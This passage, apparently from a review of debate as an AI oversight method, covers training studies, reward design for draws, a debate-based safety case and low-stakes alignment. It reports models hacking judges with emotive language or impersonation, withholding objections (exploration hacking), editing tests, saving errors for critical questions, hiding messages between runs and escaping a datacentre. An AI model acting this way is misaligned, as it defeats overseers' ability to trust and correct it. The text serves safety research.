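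Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a milder outcome with programs graded by automatic tests. Earlier work had found that training suffers little when up to 15% of rewards are randomly wrong, because the errors average out. But a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about a hundred. With the original tests, about 48% of the undeserved rewards went to code that was verifiably wrong. Yet after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of undeserved rewards had not grown.

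That is reassuring about errors where weak tests pass a wrong program. A correct program normally passes those tests too, so the margin between the two is zero rather than negative, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts no growth. Zhang's result doesn't cover cases where the wrong answer earns more than the right one, and it comes from small models and short training.

Margins can also change during training, so a margin measured beforehand may not last. A model can learn to write more convincing wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics using self-play and a judge with no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

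### Two studies of debate training

Researchers who trained debaters at first mainly measured whether judges became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear improvement, after a 2023 attempt had found no significant one. Two studies from the summer of 2026 instead let Alice choose her own answers and measured whether they improved.

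In the July study, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work, a proposer solved competition mathematics problems and a critic attacked the solution. Both were the same open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another that was rewarded directly for correct answers. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate reached an accuracy between those of the two comparison runs, so the critic appeared to help. With Qwen as the judge, the results no longer differed clearly, because Qwen could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

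The size of the gain is uncertain because the published comparison used one random seed and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer alone. The DeepMind researchers add that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training. They think this is why the July study limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, which left room for improvement.

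In a four-turn version with the weak judge, the share of proposals the judge classified correctly fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected a larger share of the correct ones. The critic had learned to hack the judge by condemning every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would often agree with the proposer at first, then denounce the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend more gradually.

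The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. Right answers rarely won, but they presumably won more often than wrong ones, as with the judge in the table who rejects nearly everything. If the critic became so persuasive that no answer ever won, the margin would be zero and the proposer would stop learning.

The DeepMind team's August study used stronger models and harder problems. Alice and Bob were both Gemini 2.5 Flash-class models, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

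| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked, when it declined without Bob but held steady with him. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. When the researchers started Alice with an instruction to give wrong final answers, debate training still brought her to roughly the usual peak accuracy, as expected when the average margin is positive, though training without Bob did too.

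These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. The limit prevents this, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

Bob can, by design, earn less by being honest than by being dishonest. He receives one minus Alice's reward, so when she is right he earns more by attacking her than by agreeing. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. The researchers accept this because they discard Bob after training, and they compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But Alice and Bob share a single set of weights, so what the model learns in one role may interfere with the other.

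In a separate experiment, Bob earned a reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved slowly. He learned much better when he classified Alice's answers himself, so he could evidently recognise many errors that he could not convince the judge were errors. Some judges also gain little from a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports failures where the judge merely summarised the critic's reasoning, or was already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could check for both problems before using verdicts as rewards.

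### What a draw should pay

Treating an undecided verdict as a draw raises the problem of what it should pay. Let a win pay 1, a loss 0 and a draw *u*. Suppose an honest Alice would win with probability *w*, lose with probability *l* and otherwise draw, but could force a draw by making her argument impossible to follow. Honesty pays more only if

*w* + *u*(1 − *w* − *l*) > *u*, or *u* < *w*/(*w* + *l*)

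The reward for a draw must therefore be less than the fraction of decided debates that an honest debater wins. If an honest debater wins 60% of all debates and loses 10%, the reward must be below about 0.86.

A reward of zero for a draw would be too low. On some questions the honest answer can only lead to a draw, because the judge cannot follow the case for it. If a draw earns nothing, a lie that fools the judge once in a hundred debates earns more than honesty. In general, if the lie wins with probability *f* and loses with probability *g*, honesty earns more only if the reward for a draw, *u*, is greater than *f*/(*f* + *g*). If a lie wins 10% of the time and loses 30%, *u* must be greater than 0.25.

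Splitting the reward equally in a draw, so that *u* is 0.5, satisfies both conditions in these examples, but it fails once the judge is misled. Suppose the lie wins 30% of the time and loses 10%, while honesty on other questions wins and loses equally often. Then *u* must be above 0.75 for the first kind of question and below 0.5 for the second, so no single value works for both.

There is little evidence from training. The DeepMind team tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training without Bob. This could be because draws are a bad idea or because the reward for a draw was set wrong in those runs. Their main experiments already included something similar. The judge voted eight times and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, so an even split gave each debater half. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, describes a scheme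 based on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater defending it gains a little and the other loses a little.

Bob also needs an incentive to contest false answers. Lechner and colleagues point out that minimising his worst-case losses does not give him one, because Alice may be right every time, and then all his strategies lose equally. In their example, Alice can use either of two arguments on a yes-or-no question. The first always reveals the truth, while the second leads the judge to rule whichever way Bob's reply points. If Bob always agrees with her, Alice has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument, winning, and repeating the mistake forever. They therefore propose scoring Bob by regret, which leaves out the rounds he could not have won. To minimise regret in the example, Bob always opposes Alice, and she soon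 finds the right answer.

### Scoring probabilities instead of counting wins

Win-or-lose rewards also encourage overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Their 2020 protocol therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. The version they chose measures how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 bits. When it is false, the honest debater gains log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 bits. On average the honest debater comes out ahead by

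0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.12 bits

Barnes and Christiano accordingly trained for the highest expected score instead of the most wins.

An obfuscated argument removes nearly all of this advantage. If one leaf in 1,024 is false, the honest debater gives a randomly chosen leaf a 99.9% chance of being true. An opponent defending the false conclusion loses only about 0.002 bits on average by saying 99.99%, and nothing by saying 99.9%.

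A scoring rule also rewards debaters for predicting the judge's ruling, which may be wrong. Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of claim only 60% of the time, although 98% of such claims are true. A debater who says 60% then scores about 1.3 bits higher on average than one who honestly says 98%. That gap is roughly ten times the advantage of being honest in the example with an accurate judge.

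## What a guarantee with exceptions supports in practice

Even if training goes well, a system trained by debate will still give some wrong answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that such a system is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

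### From debate training to a claim about safety

In this setting, an AI company uses an AI system for its own AI research. One copy of the system gives advice and cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work.

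The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, even if it is able to. Buhl and colleagues consider false research results, malicious code hidden in the output and escape from the datacentre, but they work through only the first of these. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available to them.
2. Debaters who play this well answer wrongly on at most a small share of questions.
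3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three steps of the argument limit the share of bad outputs, and the fourth is the claim that the company can tolerate that share, so the argument does not require every answer to be right.

For the second step, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process that is impractical to run, in which the debaters follow every path through the argument and the judge rules on the claim at the end of each one. A developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are true. Obfuscated arguments would undermine the first claim, so the sketch assumes a protocol in which debaters do not benefit from making them, such as prover-estimator debate.

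In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains that breaking a broad safety claim into parts lets researchers work on them in parallel, some with proofs and others with experiments. The parts of the safety claim for debate are at very different stages.

| What the developer must show | Support that the sketch offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters of limited size exist | A proof | Theory, though the proven limit on Bob's size is enormous |
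| Training has stopped improving them | Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs | Measurable once a system exists |
| They have stopped near the best possible play | Results on much simpler games | Open |
| Debate matches the full process | A proof that obfuscation does not pay | Theory |
| Judges are accurate enough | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Experiment, which may not carry over to other questions |
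| Small errors do not change the conclusions | None | Open |
| The error rate holds up in use | Continued training | Theory for simple models, expectation for neural networks |
| The remaining errors cannot do serious harm | Analysis of possible attacks and a count of bad actions | Expert judgement |

Buhl and colleagues see a major gap in the third row because of what they call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might know a decisive objection and never raise it. The developer would need evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it. Such evidence would also be evidence against collusion, since Bob gives up a reward when he keeps quiet about a flaw.

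In the sketch, the protocol is expected to return no answer when an argument is too sensitive to errors. But in the published version, Alice always answers yes or no, so a trained system could still answer questions that depend on such arguments, even though it had little incentive in training to answer them truthfully. To get the safety that the sketch describes, somebody would first have to check whether an answer has a stable argument.

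Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety case is possible with current techniques. Anthropic similarly thought that none of its own sketches of safety cases fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally want a limit on the probability of catastrophe instead.

### Small losses and ruinous ones

If a company's system is right 95% of the time, 10,000 decisions may include 500 errors. If each error wastes an hour of a programmer's time, the company loses 500 hours and carries on. But if one error in a thousand is ruinous, the company has about a 39% chance of at least one ruinous error in those 10,000 decisions, and the correct decisions would not make up for it.

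*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. Only average performance counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is therefore not low-stakes if the AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

It also matters whether people can notice and undo an error. A company can withdraw a false research result, but only if someone realizes it is false. Anthropic warns that misaligned models doing alignment research could sabotage it in ways people "fail to notice or unwind". Errors in training can also spread to a model's other behavior. Li and colleagues cite research in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by editing the tests, and then behaved dishonestly in unrelated settings.

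Since nobody can tell where the judge's rulings go wrong, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as the worst thing an adversary could do. They then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and whether the agent could fit that many into one run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. An average run then contains ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in five million contains 30 or more. But a 1% average error rate doesn't guarantee independence. Over 100 runs there are 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could put 30 into each of 33 runs and almost none into the others. Without independence, the 1% rate ensures only that no more than a third of runs are sabotaged. Lowering that limit to one run in a thousand would take an error rate of about 1 in 33,000.

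In the sketch, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times as a last check, and the company uses the paper only if every debate ends with the verdict that it is true. Repeating the debate helps against verdicts that are wrong by chance, but not against a flaw that goes undetected every time.

### When the errors fall on critical questions

Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are critical and a system answers 95% of all the questions correctly. It makes 500 errors, so it could get every critical question wrong and still be right on 96% of the rest. An average bound rules this out only when it allows fewer errors than there are critical questions.

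| Right answers overall | Errors in 10,000 questions | Guaranteed right answers to the 100 critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 0 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 99 |

The theorem on prover-estimator training guarantees that more than 1 − 5ε of answers are right, so it could give the result in the last row if ε were 0.00002. In the example with three levels of splitting, Alice's arguments could then be unstable on at most about 1 question in 4 million.

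If errors were unrelated to a question's importance, the system in the first row would get only about five critical questions wrong. The actual number could be lower or higher. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when a mistake would be severe, though they offer no evidence for this. But an agent that wants to do harm has reason to save its errors for critical questions. Judges may also be biased on critical questions, such as whether a safety scheme works. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving notes that many organisations plan to use these methods for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

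A guarantee that covers each question separately, such as that of Li and colleagues, can protect critical questions. In the example with a catch rate of 1/27, 122 debates per question could still miss an average of one lie across 100 critical questions. If the protocol's conditions hold, about 244 debates per question reduce the chance of missing even one lie across all 100 to 1%. That requires 24,400 rulings in total, which are worth making if the questions are important enough.

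A developer could also try to show that the system does not choose which questions it gets wrong. This would mean comparing its error rates on critical and ordinary questions of similar difficulty, using questions with known answers. Equal rates would be reassuring only if the system could not detect that it was being tested.

The third is to choose more of the test questions from the critical ones. If a system fails on 10% of critical questions and on nothing else, a random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of containing no failures. A sample of 300 critical questions would almost certainly contain several failures. A random sample would need about 30,000 questions to include as many critical ones.

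The same idea works in training, because an average-case guarantee applies to whatever mix of questions the developer trains on. If half of the training questions are critical, a system that answers 95% of all the training questions correctly must answer at least 90% of the critical ones correctly. In both cases, someone has to recognise the critical questions in advance.

### When the questions change after training

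An average-case guarantee no longer holds once people start asking a different mix of questions. Christiano proposes to keep training on the questions that actually arise. Suppose a company retrains its system after every 1,000 decisions, and a new programming language comes to account for a fifth of them. If the system gets half of those wrong, it makes about 100 errors before the first update. The company can tolerate these errors if the stakes are low, and the next round of training includes the new language.

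He also states the goal as a formula. Let *D* be the greatest loss that one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions between updates and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss should be at most some constant times

*D* × *k* × √*T*

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Theorists have proved such bounds for convex problems, where a learner that keeps moving downhill always reaches the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold.

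The formula assumes that training penalises every mistake. Buhl and colleagues add a second term, *D* × ε × *T*, for a share ε of errors that debate never corrects. With *D* at 1, *k* at 100, ε at 5% and the unknown constants set to 1, the two terms compare as follows:

| Decisions | Loss while the system adapts | Loss from errors that training never corrects | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
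| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.15 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 5 million | 0.06 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because even a system that made the worst possible mistake every time would lose only 1 per decision. In later rows, the loss from adapting becomes small, and uncorrected errors account for most of the total. More training cannot bring the average loss below 0.05, because the judge rewards those errors or fails to notice them.

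An update also cannot undo harm that has already happened. It may create new danger, because continued training can make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may need fewer bad actions to sabotage a project.

New questions can also confuse the judge, a problem Wei Dai raised in the discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A debater might ask a question that the judge has never considered, and the judge might give a muddled answer or need a long time to think. Training on muddled answers then teaches the system the wrong lesson. Irving broadly agreed and suggested writing parts of a subject down formally, as code or proofs, so that fewer questions depend on human judgement. People could check these formal descriptions by answering the kinds of question they can still judge reliably.

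### What a correct verdict leaves open

Alice can argue for a true conclusion and still choose her argument for another purpose. Suppose she argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several true arguments would win the debate, so she can pick one whose evidence hints at neglect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives this example. It models a debater as having a task objective, such as winning, and a latent objective, which is some further effect on whoever sees the transcript. The paper studies debaters who pursue the latent objective while still doing well at the task.

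Holland and colleagues' main result concerns the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for every step. Suppose she knows whether a hidden fact, unrelated to the verdict, is true or false. She adds a tiny amount Δ to every probability if it is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Holland and colleagues measure the leak in bits, as how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the fact.

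They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150 times the protocol's sensitivity limit *K*, Alice wins almost exactly as often as she would without the bias. The leak over *T* steps grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T* until it reaches some fixed share of all the information about the fact. The proof of this growth rate assumes that every step's probability lies between 1% and 99%.

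With *K* equal to 1, the bias has to stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so a single step reveals almost nothing, like one toss of a slightly weighted coin. The leak becomes substantial after about 2,400², or 5.8 million, steps. In their discussion, Holland and colleagues describe the leak as growing with Δ × *T*, which would make it substantial after only about 2,400 steps, but their theorem supports only the slower rate.

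The theorem supports a weaker conclusion about the bridge than the example suggests, because it measures what a transcript contains, not whether a judge would be persuaded. To recover the hidden fact, a reader would need to know the unbiased probabilities and the code Alice was using. A person ruling on one disputed step would not recover it, but another copy of the same model might. This matters for the safety case, which relies on resetting the datacentre so that one run cannot coordinate with the next. If later runs can read earlier papers, a completely truthful paper could carry a message between runs.

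As a countermeasure, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps. This exposes a steady bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. With a bias that large, Alice wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5. A window of 256 steps catches a bias of 1/2,400, but the judge then has to examine 256 steps instead of one. Alice could also evade the check by alternating the direction of her bias in a pattern the reader knows, because her average would then show no drift. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the steady bias.

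Buhl and colleagues had already noted that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims may miss statements that are true but misleading. They propose also debating the agent's individual actions, which would catch some of these statements but not a series of harmless-looking choices that together cause harm.

### The dispute over partial assurance

Buhl and colleagues defend an incomplete guarantee partly by describing its possible uses. Early systems with human-level abilities might do essential alignment research in settings where no single decision matters much, and their results could help make later systems safe. The guarantee could also be one argument alongside tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. For decisions with higher stakes, they suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them, though they say this would not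 be enough by itself.

Christiano argues for solving the low-stakes problem first because it is no harder than the full problem and solving it would be real progress. But he does not think low stakes make a situation safe. Even if every big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days, things could still go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

In the discussion of the safety case sketch, Dai questions the human judgement on which everything else depends. He argues that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Left alone, they may still make progress, but he doubts that the process can withstand much pressure from systems optimising against it. He does not expect formal theories to help, because people can see that these theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where they hold.

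Irving replied that Newtonian physics is wrong but still useful. Long before physicists had a better theory, they knew the speeds and scales at which they had tested it. Debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgement has proved reliable, and the system would then decline to answer. He accepts that this limits what people can get from their AI systems. The limit is acceptable only if people can do without the answers the system declines to give, and they may not be able to if rival AI systems are using those answers.

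Other critics doubted that the safety case would ever apply. One argued that getting the evidence it needs against exploration hacking means, in the worst case, making an AI system reveal anything it knows that people could check, and that this is most of the alignment problem. Another expected the system to persuade people to let it out of the datacentre, and did not expect a long period in which AI would be capable enough to help but not vastly superhuman. A co-author of the sketch agreed that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part and that the sketch had not stressed enough that the safeguards might not be upheld. But the co-author was more hopeful that there would be a period in which other controls could deal with this, leaving debate to catch subtler sabotage.

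Both sides agree that current techniques are not good enough. They disagree about how long AI systems will be useful before they can defeat the safeguards around them, and about whether people can tell when a question is beyond their judgement. Researchers could already study the second point by taking questions on which human judgement is known to fail and seeing whether a debate leads the judge to decline to rule or to give a confident wrong answer.
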